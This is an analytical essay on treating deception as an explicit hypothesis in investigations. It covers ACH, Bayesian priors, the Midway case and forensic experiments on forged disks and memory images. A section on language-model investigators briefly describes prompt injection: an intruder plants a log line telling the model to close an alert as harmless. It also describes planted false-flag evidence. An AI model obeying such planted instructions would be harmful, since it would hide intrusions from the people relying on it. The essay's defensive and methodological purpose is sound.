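# Treating Deception as an Explicit Hypothesis in Investigations by Analysts and Language Models

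## Why an investigation needs a hypothesis that the evidence is deceptive

Intelligence analysts, detectives and computer-security teams explain events from the traces those events leave, and sometimes the culprit has arranged the traces. A deception hypothesis is the explanation that a named or describable party arranged some of the evidence so that the investigator would believe something false. In the 1980s, American intelligence analysts began to teach a systematic way of testing such hypotheses, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The investigator lists the possible explanations, scores how well each item of evidence fits each one, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. Language models that investigate computer break-ins now face the same problem of arranged evidence, because an intruder can write part of what the model reads.

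An invented case shows what can go wrong when the list of explanations leaves out deception. Someone has copied a company's customer database, and the investigator considers two explanations, that the database administrator did it or that an outside intruder did. In fact, an intruder did it after taking control of the administrator's laptop and planting two items there to incriminate her. In the table, a plus marks evidence that fits an explanation and a minus marks evidence that conflicts with it. The last column shows the explanation the investigator has not yet considered.

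| Evidence | The administrator copied the data | An intruder copied the data | An intruder copied the data and framed the administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop's browser history lists searches for the price of customer data | + | − | + |
| A draft email on the laptop offers the data to a competitor | + | − | + |
| The office network gateway logged a connection from an unknown foreign address to the laptop during the copying | − | + | + |
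| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the investigator considers only the first two explanations, the intruder has two minuses and the administrator has one, so the investigator drops the true explanation. The intruder has those minuses because an ordinary thief has no reason to research prices or write to a competitor from somebody else's laptop. Both minuses disappear in the last column, because a thief who wants the administrator blamed has a good reason to do these things.

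That zero is weak support for deception, though, because a story about a clever enemy can fit almost any evidence. Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who devised ACH, wrote in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) that the deception hypothesis, once assumed, is "almost immune to disconfirmation". The extra column is still useful because it shows that the browser history and the email don't distinguish a guilty administrator from a framed one, so the investigator now has to take the gateway log seriously.

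### How ACH works

Heuer set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A group first brainstorms hypotheses, up to about seven, which is as many as anyone can manage. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things that ought to be there. These items become the rows of a matrix, and the hypotheses become the columns. The analyst works along each row, judging how one item bears on every hypothesis, and only afterwards works down the columns to judge the hypotheses. Then the analyst returns to the few items that decided the result and asks what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. Finally, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and names future observations that would change the conclusion.

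Working row by row exposes evidence that feels persuasive but doesn't help the analyst choose between hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Most of the evidence for a favourite explanation turns out to fit its rivals too. Anyone can list many pluses for any reasonable hypothesis, but a clear conflict is harder to find, and a single one may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Heuer therefore has the analyst count the minuses, which mark conflicts. He calls the count a rough ranking because some conflicts matter far more than others.

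If one solid piece of contrary evidence can eliminate a hypothesis, a deceiver needs to forge only one. In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally point out that scientists can proceed by elimination because nature does not try to fool them. They argue that when an adversary shapes the evidence, the most likely hypothesis may be the one with the most evidence against it. They also object to Heuer's advice to delete items that barely discriminate between hypotheses. A deceiver will fake or hide the strong indicators first, and the weak ones left untouched may be the only evidence against the false story.

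Heuer recognized part of this problem. He suggests marking each item in the matrix for how easily someone could fake it, and considering how the other side's planner would see the motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits of a deception. But both steps are optional, and an analyst in a hurry will skip them.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, go further and worry that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. In their example, an analyst reads the detection of krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country as a sign of uranium enrichment. Krypton actually escapes when a plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, but their reasoning still holds. Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst starts with a 10% probability of a weapons programme and that such a programme would produce detectable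 krypton 90% of the time. If countries without a programme show krypton only 5% of the time, the detection raises the probability to 67%. If pipeline testing raises that 5% to 50%, the probability reaches only 17%. A government could also release krypton deliberately to frighten its neighbours.

The analyst therefore has to ask how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. Stech and Elsässer build that question into a modified procedure, ACH-CD (the CD stands for counter-deception), which also requires hypotheses about deception. Their criticism of Heuer is a little harsh, because he does suggest asking, for each cell of the matrix, how probable the evidence would be under that hypothesis. But that question helps with the krypton only if the matrix already includes "pipelines" and "a bluff" as hypotheses.

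Heuer argues that analysts should include deception among their hypotheses because they tend to reject it when they see no sign of it, yet a competent deceiver leaves few signs. A hypothesis with no evidence for it is unproven, and it is disproved only when there is positive evidence against it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses the example of India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer says the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically have expected to see preparations if India were hiding them. He allows an analyst to set the deception hypothesis aside after a systematic search finds nothing, so the rule does not justify permanent suspicion.

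### Where the practice came from

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) grew out of a dispute about deception. In the 1960s, the CIA was divided over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected. Some senior officers believed the KGB had sent him. According to the CIA's memorial article *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, Heuer read the thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, then read the rebuttal and found it even more persuasive. He concluded that both were written like lawyers' briefs, with evidence selected to support one side, so he looked for a method that would make analysts compare explanations instead of arguing for one.

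He published his psychological groundwork first, in an essay on cognitive factors in Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a report that the Naval Postgraduate School prepared for the CIA, and then in a 1981 journal article. His central claim is that people interpret contrary evidence to fit what they already believe. They can do this because information arrives in small pieces, and no single piece is enough to overturn their current view. It is therefore easy to deceive people by reinforcing an existing belief, and even leaks of the real plan may do the deceiver little harm.

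Heuer describes how British intelligence, during the Second World War, tried to expose one of the German agents it had turned, to make its other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans kept believing in the agent however blatant his behaviour became. Heuer also cites an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received random feedback about their success. Participants kept the impression of their own ability that the feedback had given them, even after the experimenters explained that it was meaningless. So an investigator who discovers a forgery may go on believing what the forgery suggested.

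Heuer cited Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968 as historical support. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. The victims had some warning in every case. The 91% is a poor guide to how often deception works in general, because a collection of surprises over-represents victims who judged badly. The cases do show that warnings alone often fail to help.

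In 1984, a CIA conference on deception recommended a course in deception analysis. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) dates the first course to 1985, with students from across the US intelligence agencies. Heuer helped design and teach it, and ACH became one of its standard methods. The date of ACH itself is less certain. Pope and colleagues write that Heuer developed it in the mid- to late 1970s, but Bruce, who ran the course with him, describes it as still new in 1990.

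That year a recent graduate of the course used ACH to re-examine a fire at a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Analysts had reported that the fire had put the plant out of action, but the plant was still producing. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. This is an impressive success, but it is a single case, and the person who recounts it helped to create the course. It doesn't show how often the same training led analysts to mistake real events for staged ones.

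### Four errors that hide deception

Stech and Elsässer, drawing on earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, divide the failure to notice deception into four errors. They attribute all four to the rarity of deception, because mental shortcuts that work well for common events work badly for rare ones. The invented database theft can illustrate each error.

The investigator may overlook the foreign connection in the gateway log or dismiss it as irrelevant, which is poor anomaly detection. Or the investigator may blame the equipment, deciding that the gateway's clock was wrong or the address lookup was out of date. Stech and Elsässer call this misattribution, and it is tempting because collection faults are common. A more careful investigator may accept that the connection was real but still not treat it as a possible sign of deception, so it stays in the file unexplained.

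Even an investigator who suspects a frame-up can make the last error by noting the suspicion without developing it. The investigator does not work out who would want the administrator blamed, what else that person would have had to do, or whether the remaining evidence fits. The investigator then rejects the deception hypothesis because it is less developed than its rival.

Stech and Elsässer use ACH to address only one of the four errors, the failure to connect an anomaly with a deception hypothesis. Adding a column for deception to the ACH matrix doesn't help an investigator who never noticed the foreign connection or has already attributed it to a wrong clock.

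### What a language-model investigator reads

A language-model investigator is a language model that reads alerts, logs and files, explains an incident and sometimes acts on its explanation. Software passes the alert to the model as text. The model then uses tools to get more records, for instance by searching stored logs or listing the programs running on a computer, and the software adds each result to the model's input. Finally, the model writes its explanation. Some organisations may also let it order containment, which means actions that limit the incident, such as isolating a computer, blocking a domain or resetting an account.

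Intruders can write much of the evidence that an investigator reads. On a computer they control, they can create files, change timestamps and edit the command history, and with administrator rights they can forge or delete the local logs. They can also write into the logs of machines they never entered, because a web server logs whatever browser name the visitor's software supplies, and a login server may log whatever username somebody types. Copies of logs on a separate server are harder to reach, as are records from a network gateway that the intruders do not control.

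Planted evidence consists of records or files that an adversary created, altered or selected to mislead, and that contain no instructions to the reader. The definition includes selected records because true records can also mislead; Bruce likewise counts true but tailored information as a means of deception. An intruder who deletes half a log and leaves the accurate remainder has planted evidence. Planted evidence that points to another culprit, as the draft email does, is a false flag.

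Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the intruder tries to make the model follow instructions placed where it will read them, such as a line in a log with an instruction to close the alert as harmless. The draft email in the database theft contains no instructions, so a filter that removed every hidden instruction would leave it in place. The email works if the model reasons sensibly from a false record. A human analyst could be misled in the same way, which is why the older work on intelligence is relevant to these systems.

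Heuer's case for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) rests on human psychology, so it may not fully apply to language models. The same is true of *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making*, which proposes a version of ACH for responding to computer incidents, as a guard against biases such as the base rate fallacy and confirmation bias. People need a written matrix partly because they can hold only a few hypotheses in mind, a limit that hardly applies in the same form to a model with thousands of log lines in its input. Experiments are needed to determine whether models also explain away contrary evidence, as people do.

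### Misses and false alarms

An investigator looking for planted evidence can miss it by taking it for genuine, or raise a false alarm by taking genuine evidence for planted. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed military plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fake, and the enemy believed all five. The other five were real, and the enemy rejected four of them as fake. That is nine mistakes in ten judgments (five misses and four false alarms), where tossing a coin would have produced about five. Ten cases from a history of surprises prove little about rates, but they show that victims of deception were not simply too trusting.

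Heuer doubted that telling analysts to be more alert would help. An alert analyst grows sceptical of all the evidence and relies more on prior beliefs to decide what to keep. Evidence that conflicts with those beliefs then looks deceptive, but if the deceiver has been reinforcing them, the conflicting evidence is genuine. In November 1977, President Sadat was sincere when he announced that he would visit Jerusalem, but Israeli military intelligence judged that the visit was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

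We don't yet know whether naming deception makes an investigator better at telling planted evidence from genuine, or only readier to call anything planted. Researchers can measure the two effects separately, using the statistic d′ for the first and c for the second. In an invented example, an investigator examines 100 planted records and 100 genuine ones, and calls 40 of the planted records and 10 of the genuine ones planted. After an instruction to consider deception, the figures rise to 70 and 40. The investigator catches 30 more planted records but also misjudges 30 more genuine ones, so the number of correct judgments stays at 130 out of 200. In a real incident, most records are genuine. If only 10 records in 1,000 were planted, the same change in rates would catch three more planted records and add 297 false alarms.

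## Deciding when to add the deception hypothesis and how to word it

A competent deceiver leaves few signs, so intelligence analysts consider deception without waiting for one. They first ask whether anybody was in a position to deceive them. Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, arranged the questions in four checklists. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, an article for general readers, explains the checklists. The last column of the table adapts the questions to a computer intrusion.

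| Checklist | Questions about an intelligence source | Questions about a computer intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Who would gain by deceiving us, through which channel, and at what risk and cost? Could they tell whether it had worked? | Who gains if we blame the wrong person or close the case? Which machines and accounts did the intruder control? Can the intruder read our email and see what we believe? |
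| Past opposition practices | Has this opponent deceived people before? Does this case fit the pattern? Have circumstances changed? | Has this group forged logs or imitated another group before? Has a group with no such history acquired a reason to start? |
| Manipulability of sources | Does the source have direct access to the facts? Could the suspected deceiver control it? | Which program wrote this record, and on which machine? Could somebody with the intruder's rights have changed it? |
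| Evaluation of evidence | Does the critical item check out? Do other sources confirm it or conflict with it? Is anything missing? | Does another system confirm the record on which our conclusion rests? Which record ought to exist and doesn't? |

The article applies the checklists to the film *Interstellar*, in which an astronaut stranded on an uninhabitable planet sends false data so that a ship will come for him. He had a spotless record, so the questions about past practice gave no warning. The other checklists did better because he had a strong motive and nobody could check his data. But much the same was true of another astronaut whose planet the crew was considering. The checklists measure how easily somebody could deceive the investigator, not how likely they are to have done so.

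An intruder with administrator rights on a server can always forge its local logs, and nearly always wants the investigation to fail. If the investigator asks only whether the intruder had the means and motive to plant evidence, the answer will be yes in almost every serious break-in. It is more useful to ask about one record at a time. For example, the intruder could have rewritten the server's command history but perhaps not the gateway's traffic records, and had a reason to hide the theft but perhaps none to blame a particular accountant.

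*A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), the Defense Intelligence Agency's training manual for American military analysts, warns that analysts too often leave deception to a separate review. It recommends that they consider deception whenever they check a source, a piece of information or its relevance, and write down the result each time so that they don't forget an early doubt when newer reports arrive.

### In every case or only in some

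In Pherson's method, analysts first ask a few questions to decide whether the checklists are worth running. Has the possible deceiver done this before? Is the timing suspicious, or is a lot at stake? Does the decision depend on a single piece of information? Could the deceiver find out whether the deception had worked? *Deception Detection* (MacDonald, 2017), a blog post on the same technique, adds another warning sign: accepting the information would require the analysts to change a key assumption or move resources.

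Most alerts that a security team receives have ordinary causes, such as a forgotten password or a common virus. A filter saves the team from writing out a deception hypothesis for each one, which would leave little time for anything else. But the filter works worst against the best deceivers. The question about history would not flag somebody who forges evidence for the first time. MacDonald's warning sign would miss many of the historical cases that Whaley collected, because the deception matched what the victim already believed and so the victim had no assumption to change.

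In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer therefore keeps deception on the list of hypotheses until the analyst can reject it "with good cause". McPherson (2010) goes further in *Deception Recognition*, a paper for the US Naval War College, and wants military commanders to keep a trained team that constantly looks for deception.

The two policies can be combined, because writing the hypothesis down takes almost no effort, while developing it takes a lot. An investigator can put deception on every list with a low starting probability, then use the checklists to decide how much work it deserves. In a routine virus infection, it may stay a single line. If the whole conclusion rests on one log that the intruder could have edited, the deception hypothesis deserves its own column in the matrix and a search for records that would refute it. A language model can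 write the extra column in seconds, so labour matters less for a model than for a human analyst, and false alarms matter more.

Adding a deception hypothesis does little harm as long as the investigator keeps its probability in line with the evidence, since a hypothesis that starts at 1% takes only one percentage point from the others combined. It becomes a problem when the investigator words it so loosely that every new record seems to support it.

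### How to word it

The hypothesis "We are being deceived" fits any evidence. If the logs implicate an employee, the deceiver could have forged them, and if they implicate nobody, the deceiver could have wiped them. Because no finding can count against the hypothesis, none can support it.

A specific deception hypothesis can gain more support from evidence than a vague one, because the probabilities of all the possible findings under any hypothesis must add up to 100%. Suppose that a log could implicate any one of 30 employees. If the hypothesis is only that somebody framed one of them, each has about a 3% chance of being the victim. A thief who stole one of the 30 passwords at random would give each of them the same 3%, so a log that names one employee doesn't help the investigator choose between framing and random theft. Now suppose the hypothesis is that an intruder framed the one employee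 who had just resigned. This might make a log naming that employee 90% likely, which leaves only 10% for everything else the log could contain. A log that names that employee then supports the hypothesis over random theft, and a log that names anyone else counts against it. However, the specific hypothesis must start with a lower probability, because the intruder might have framed someone else.

The dispute over Iraq's weapons shows how much the wording of a deception hypothesis can matter. In September 2002, the White House published *A Decade of Deception and Defiance*, which accused Saddam Hussein of developing forbidden weapons. McPherson recounts that Hussein, after his capture, told his interrogator that Iraq no longer had them. He had kept this secret to stop Iran from attacking. "Iraq is deceiving us" was true, but it covers both hiding weapons and pretending to have them, which call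 for very different policies. McPherson thinks a dedicated team might have prevented the war, but it could have done so only if someone on the team had written down the bluff as a separate hypothesis.

A usable deception hypothesis names or describes the deceiver, states the false belief the deceiver wanted to create, lists the records the deceiver could access, and specifies what the investigator should and should not find if the hypothesis is true.

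In *Toward practical cyber counter deception*, Porter suggests describing the deceiver by asking how large and well organised a group the operation would require. Porter argues that methods from physical warfare transfer badly to computer networks because they assume that the deceiver has limited resources. An intruder can make a thousand forged files as easily as one. But some things are still scarce on a network. To frame an employee who has resigned, somebody has to learn about the resignation, understand how the employee works and keep control of the right machines for long enough.

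When listing the expected findings, it helps to separate a fault in one record from a coordinated deception, as Stech and Elsässer do. A single observation may not show which it was, because fog can spoil an aerial photograph in the same way as smoke from an enemy's generator, and a greedy informer can invent the same report as a double agent. But a coordinated deception should leave the same false story in many records over time, while unrelated faults have no common plan behind them. In a computer case, a wrong clock shifts the times on one machine, whereas an intruder who wants to frame somebody has to make several records agree. The false story should then appear only in records the intruder could alter.

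### How to set a prior

The prior is the probability an investigator gives to a hypothesis before weighing the evidence at hand. Ideally it comes from a count of past cases. If 3 of the last 100 similar break-ins had involved planted evidence, the investigator would start the deception hypothesis at 3%.

Nobody seems to have published a sound count of this kind. Stech and Elsässer call deception "relatively rare" and Porter calls strategic deception in cyberspace "rife", but neither gives a rate. Both may be right, since Porter writes about campaigns by states, which are a small part of computer crime.

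Figures on how often intruders delete logs or hide their programs would not show how often they plant evidence, since deletion could be common even if planting is rare. An intruder who wipes a log is trying to keep the investigator from learning anything, which requires no knowledge of the company. Planting evidence takes more knowledge and leaves more to get wrong, because the intruder has to make the investigator believe a particular story.

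Planted evidence is hard to count, even for researchers with access to thousands of cases. They can count only what somebody detected, and a successful frame-up appears in the statistics as a crime by the person framed, which makes planting look rarer than it is. But people are more likely to write up a clever forgery than a dull theft, which makes planting look more common than it is. We don't know which error is larger.

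The investigator can still build a rough prior from parts that are easier to judge. Suppose outsiders commit half of all thefts like this one, and one in 50 of those outsiders would frame this employee. Multiplying the two gives a prior of 1%. The guess of one in 50 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the investigator should repeat the analysis with priors of 0.1% and 10%. If the conclusion is the same for all three, not knowing the true rate doesn't matter.

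The checklists help here too. Investigators can use motive and past practice to set the prior probability of deception. They can decide how much weight to give a record by considering how easily somebody could alter it and whether other records confirm it. If they use the same fact for both judgments, they count it twice.

### The engineer who resigned

In an invented case, somebody copies 4,000 design files from a company's file server at two in the morning. The server's log lists the account used as that of an engineer who resigned a week earlier and is working out his notice. About 30 people have access to the files. The investigator writes down three hypotheses.

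The employee hypothesis is that the engineer copied the files to use in his next job. If so, investigators should find some sign that he was in the building or connected from home, but no trace of a break-in, because he already had permission to open the files.

The ordinary-malware hypothesis is that a criminal infected a company computer, stole whatever password was on it and took whatever files looked valuable. Under this hypothesis, the criminal didn't care whom the company blamed, and the engineer's account is in the log by chance, since any of the 30 accounts could have appeared there.

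The planted-traces hypothesis is that an outside intruder copied the files and arranged records so that the company would blame the engineer and stop looking for anyone else. Under this hypothesis, the intruder had administrator rights on the file server and remote control of the engineer's laptop, and read about the resignation in the company's email, but could not reach the remote-access system, the door badges, the network gateway or a separate log server. If so, the investigator should find the engineer's traces on the file server and the laptop, and an unfamiliar administrator login in the log server's copy of the login records. There should be no connection from the engineer's home at two in the morning.

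The investigator then estimates how probable each record would be if each hypothesis were true and the records in the rows above had already been found. Taking the earlier records into account keeps the investigator from counting two closely related records as if they were independent. The last two columns give likelihood ratios, which show how many times as probable each record is under the planted-traces hypothesis as under each rival.

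| Record | Employee | Ordinary malware | Planted traces | Ratio, planted to employee | Ratio, planted to malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file server's log shows the engineer's account opening the files | 90% | 3% | 90% | 1 | 30 |
| The engineer's laptop holds a list of the copied files, dated that afternoon | 30% | 10% | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| The remote-access and badge systems show no sign of the engineer that night | 5% | 40% | 80% | 16 | 2 |
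| The gateway recorded the file server contacting an unknown foreign address every night for a month | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| The log server holds no unfamiliar administrator login | 90% | 60% | 15% | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| All five, multiplied | | | | about 13 | 45 |

Suppose the investigator starts with 50% for the employee, 49% for ordinary malware and 1% for planted traces. The first two records raise the employee to 97% and planted traces to 2%. The intruder could write both records, and they are as probable if the engineer is a victim as if he is guilty. They count heavily against ordinary malware, because a random thief would probably have used somebody else's account.

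The badge and gateway records then raise the probability of planted traces to 53%. It would be careless to conclude from this that the employee was framed, because the hypothesis also requires an unfamiliar administrator login, and the log server has no record of one. Its absence lowers the probability of planted traces to 17%, with the employee at 64% and ordinary malware at 19%. If the login had been there, the probability of planted traces would have risen to 83%. No other record in the table could have changed that probability as much in either direction at that stage, so the login was worth looking for early.

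The final result depends heavily on the prior. In the table below, the employee hypothesis always has a prior of 50%, and ordinary malware has whatever probability is left.

| Prior for planted traces | Employee | Ordinary malware | Planted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 1% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| 10% | 26% | 6% | 68% |

Planted traces overtake the employee when their prior is just under 4%. The investigator doesn't know the true rate, but can now ask a narrower question, which is whether there is any good reason to put a frame-up of this engineer above 4% before looking at the records. An intruder with a known history of framing employees might be such a reason. Without one, the engineer remains the leading suspect, though a chance of about one in three that an outsider did it is far too high for an accusation. (If the investigator had left planted traces off the list,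 the engineer would have stood at 77%.)

The same case shows the damage that vague wording does. Suppose the last hypothesis had been "somebody is deceiving us". The investigator could then have explained the missing login by assuming that the intruder had erased it, and entered 90% instead of 15% in the last row. The probability of planted traces would have ended at 55% instead of 17% on the same evidence. An intruder who can also edit the log server is possible, but this would be a more capable deceiver, so the investigator may add it as a separate hypothesis with a lower prior.

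All these percentages are shares among three explanations, and the truth may be something else, such as a colleague who knew the engineer's password.

### The Midway case

Stech and Elsässer built software for this kind of reasoning, and *Midway Revisited* applies the software to a deception from June 1942. The Japanese navy planned to invade Midway, an island in the Pacific, and destroy the American fleet when it came to defend the island. The Americans had broken enough of the Japanese codes to reconstruct most of the plan. They used false radio traffic to make their aircraft carriers appear to be far away in the South Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese and sank four of their carriers.

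For a tactical problem, the analyst states the enemy's possible goals, and the software generates hypotheses by using a planning program to work out courses of action that would achieve them. For a strategic problem, analysts supply the hypotheses themselves, and the software adds one labelled "Other" so that the list covers every possibility. Stech and Elsässer took their hypotheses for Midway from Japanese planning exercises: the Americans might be surprised and send their carriers to retake the island, be surprised and stay away, or already be waiting.

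The Japanese had thought of the ambush. During war games in May, someone suggested that American carriers might appear on the fleet's flank, but the umpire prevented any effective planning for it. The navy considered its hypotheses one at a time and never compared all the evidence with all of them. On 2 June the naval staff concluded that the Americans might be sending carriers, but the Japanese carriers did not receive the urgent message. A matrix could not have fixed that communication failure.

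Simply counting the evidence would have given only a weak warning. Of 18 items, Stech and Elsässer score nine for the Japanese assumption and nine against it, compared with ten for the ambush and seven against. They then put the evidence into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links hypotheses, events and observations by the probability of one given another. When the analyst enters an observation, the software recalculates the probability of everything connected to it. Stech and Elsässer started with what they call notional priors.

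| What the Americans would do | Prior | After the evidence up to April | After May | After 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised and send their carriers | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Be surprised and stay away | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Wait near Midway in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The jump from 9% to 98% depends on probabilities that the authors attached to the links 62 years later, knowing how the battle ended. Their count of items was nearly even, but the jump requires the evidence to be at least 380 times more probable under an ambush than under the Japanese assumption. The count also includes a scout's report of American carriers nearby, which arrived on the morning of the battle. The exercise shows that a deception hypothesis could have been made to fit the evidence very well, but not that a Japanese analyst in May 1942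 would have chosen similar numbers.

The search for informative evidence is more useful, because an analyst can do it before knowing the answer. The software calculates a likelihood ratio for each possible observation, comparing the hypothesis with its opposite. Observations with a ratio near 1 do little to distinguish the two, however striking they seem. A deceiver most needs to hide or fake the observations with ratios far from 1, so the analyst should look for those first. Often the absence of something is informative. For example, the Japanese kept hearing the carriers' radios in the South Pacific but did not sight a carrier there after 17 May. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, likewise found that Bayesian networks perform better when the analyst enters what was not observed as well as what was.

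The Americans went a step further and created informative evidence. They suspected that "AF", the target named in Japanese messages, was Midway, so they had the island report by uncoded radio that it was short of water. Japanese listeners picked up the message and told Tokyo that AF was short of water. This was a good test because it could have failed. If AF had been another island, a report about Midway's water should have appeared under a different name, and the Americans would have had to reconsider. If no such report had appeared, they would have learned little, since the Japanese might have missed the broadcast.

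Stech and Elsässer suggest that the Japanese could have run a test of their own. A feint in the Coral Sea in late May might have revealed that the American carriers had left the South Pacific, despite any radio traffic to the contrary.

An investigator could do something similar in the engineer's case by locking his account, taking away his laptop and leaving a folder of attractive but worthless designs on the server. If somebody opened the folder the following night, the engineer would be an unlikely culprit. If nobody did, the two hypotheses about outsiders would become only slightly less likely, because an intruder who already had the files might never come back.

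### Whether ACH improves judgment

Trials of ACH with people have been discouraging. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the work. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH. All 50 then decided which of four tribes a captured man came from, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. The researchers supplied the probability of each fact in each tribe, so they could calculate the right answer, which had a probability of 46%.

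Of the analysts who used ACH, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit or harm of 20 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that ACH makes no difference. A clearer difference was that only 12% of the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the untrained group. This omission was serious because the researchers' figures imply that the 12 facts alone fitted the smallest tribe (5% of the population) about as well as the correct one (30%). ACH has no step for base rates, and the training may have drawn attention away from them.

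The trained analysts also had trouble following the method. Only five of the 25 chose their answer by counting conflicts alone, as ACH requires, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. But 80% of the trained group considered how well each fact separated the tribes, compared with 32% of the untrained group, and 60% checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 4%.

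*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave to the tribes. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. The two papers report the same experiment, so agreement between them shouldn't count as a replication.

Later trials tested ACH with other people and other tasks. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content, which is closer to an investigation. ACH did not make their probabilities more coherent. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias. The students read about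 a suspect and chose 6 of 24 questions to ask. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated his guilt similarly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, so the trial measured the effect of teaching ACH more than the effect of using it.

These results are a good reason to distrust the rule of counting conflicts and to write down a prior before filling in the matrix. They are weaker evidence about whether it helps to include deception among the hypotheses. In the tribe experiment, the researchers gave both groups every hypothesis, so ACH could not help by adding one that the analysts would otherwise have overlooked. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help on a tidy problem is unlikely to help on one with missing and misleading information. That is a fair presumption about accuracy in general, but their trial could not test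 it for deception, because they had told the analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum and that everything he said was accurate.

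## Searching digital evidence for details that do not fit

A specific deception hypothesis identifies the records the suspected deceiver could have altered, so the investigator can search them for incongruities. An incongruity is a detail that should not be there, or a missing detail that should be, if the evidence is what it appears to be. R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, reasoned that an imitation must differ somewhere from the thing it imitates, since an imitation with no differences would be the thing itself. Barton Whaley, whose cases of strategic surprise Heuer cited, based a method for detecting deception on this idea. In Whaley's account, a deceiver hides something real and shows something false in its place, and either step can leave an incongruity.

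The principle implies that a difference exists, but the investigator may not recognise it. To spot a forged banknote by its watermark, a cashier has to know what the genuine watermark looks like. An investigator who doesn't know that a company copies its files to a backup server every night at midnight can't tell whether a large transfer then is odd.

The principle is harder to apply to digital evidence, because a copied file can match the original in every bit. The difference then has to be in the file's context, such as when it arrived or which program saved it. If the adversary only deleted records, there is no imitation to examine, and the investigator has to notice that records are missing.

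### Why forgers struggle to keep a computer consistent

Suppose a forger wants it to look as if the owner of a laptop visited a website last Tuesday and downloaded a picture. The forger adds a line to the browser's history. A real visit would probably also have left parts of the page in the browser's temporary storage, and the picture on the disk with a matching date. Firefox also numbers visits in the order it stores them, so a line added today but dated last Tuesday gets a higher number than Wednesday's visits, unless the forger renumbers those too.

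A forger can avoid much of this work by performing the action instead of faking the record of it. An intruder who controls the laptop remotely can open the browser and download the picture, and the computer will write consistent records because the download really happened. To discover that the owner didn't do it, the investigator has to look for traces of the remote control or signs that the owner was somewhere else. This method works less well for faking past events, because the intruder would have to turn back the computer's clock, which may also leave traces.

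### Experiments with forged disks and memory

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave graduate students a copy of a computer's disk and asked them to make it look as if somebody had visited a website and downloaded images from it. The students could use any tool and change any part of the copy. Each then received a disk copy at random, either another student's forgery or a genuine one from a computer that had visited the site, and had to decide whether it was forged.

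*Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) reviews this experiment and its successors. The eleven students who finished both halves recognised all six forgeries and four of the five genuine copies. In a second round, the forgers could alter the disk only through a script they had written, and the six students who took part made no mistakes.

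The next experiment, in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), used memory images, which are copies of a computer's working memory at one moment. In its invented scenario, police suspect a man of running a website that sells drugs. A power cut has locked his encrypted disk, so the only evidence left is a memory image of his laptop, and a corrupt investigator might have added a connection to the website's server. Twenty-three students took about 15 hours on average to forge such a connection, compared with 9 hours for the disks. Recognising a forgery took about 6 hours, and recognising a genuine image about 7. None of the students had worked with memory images before.

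The errors that exposed the forgeries were often small. One forger changed the times in the list of typed commands but not the start time of the matching program. Another swapped the two ends of the network connection, so the laptop's port number appeared where the server's should have been. A third built a new memory image on a similar machine, which kept most of the records consistent, but captured it with a different tool from the one in the scenario, so the image lacked a component that the original tool would have left behind.

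Two forgeries each deceived a student. One of the two forgers had rebuilt the scenario on a similar machine, and both had spent more time than the other forgers. One of the deceived students had spent only an hour on the examination and had never made a forgery. These are plausible reasons why the forgeries worked, but two cases can't establish them.

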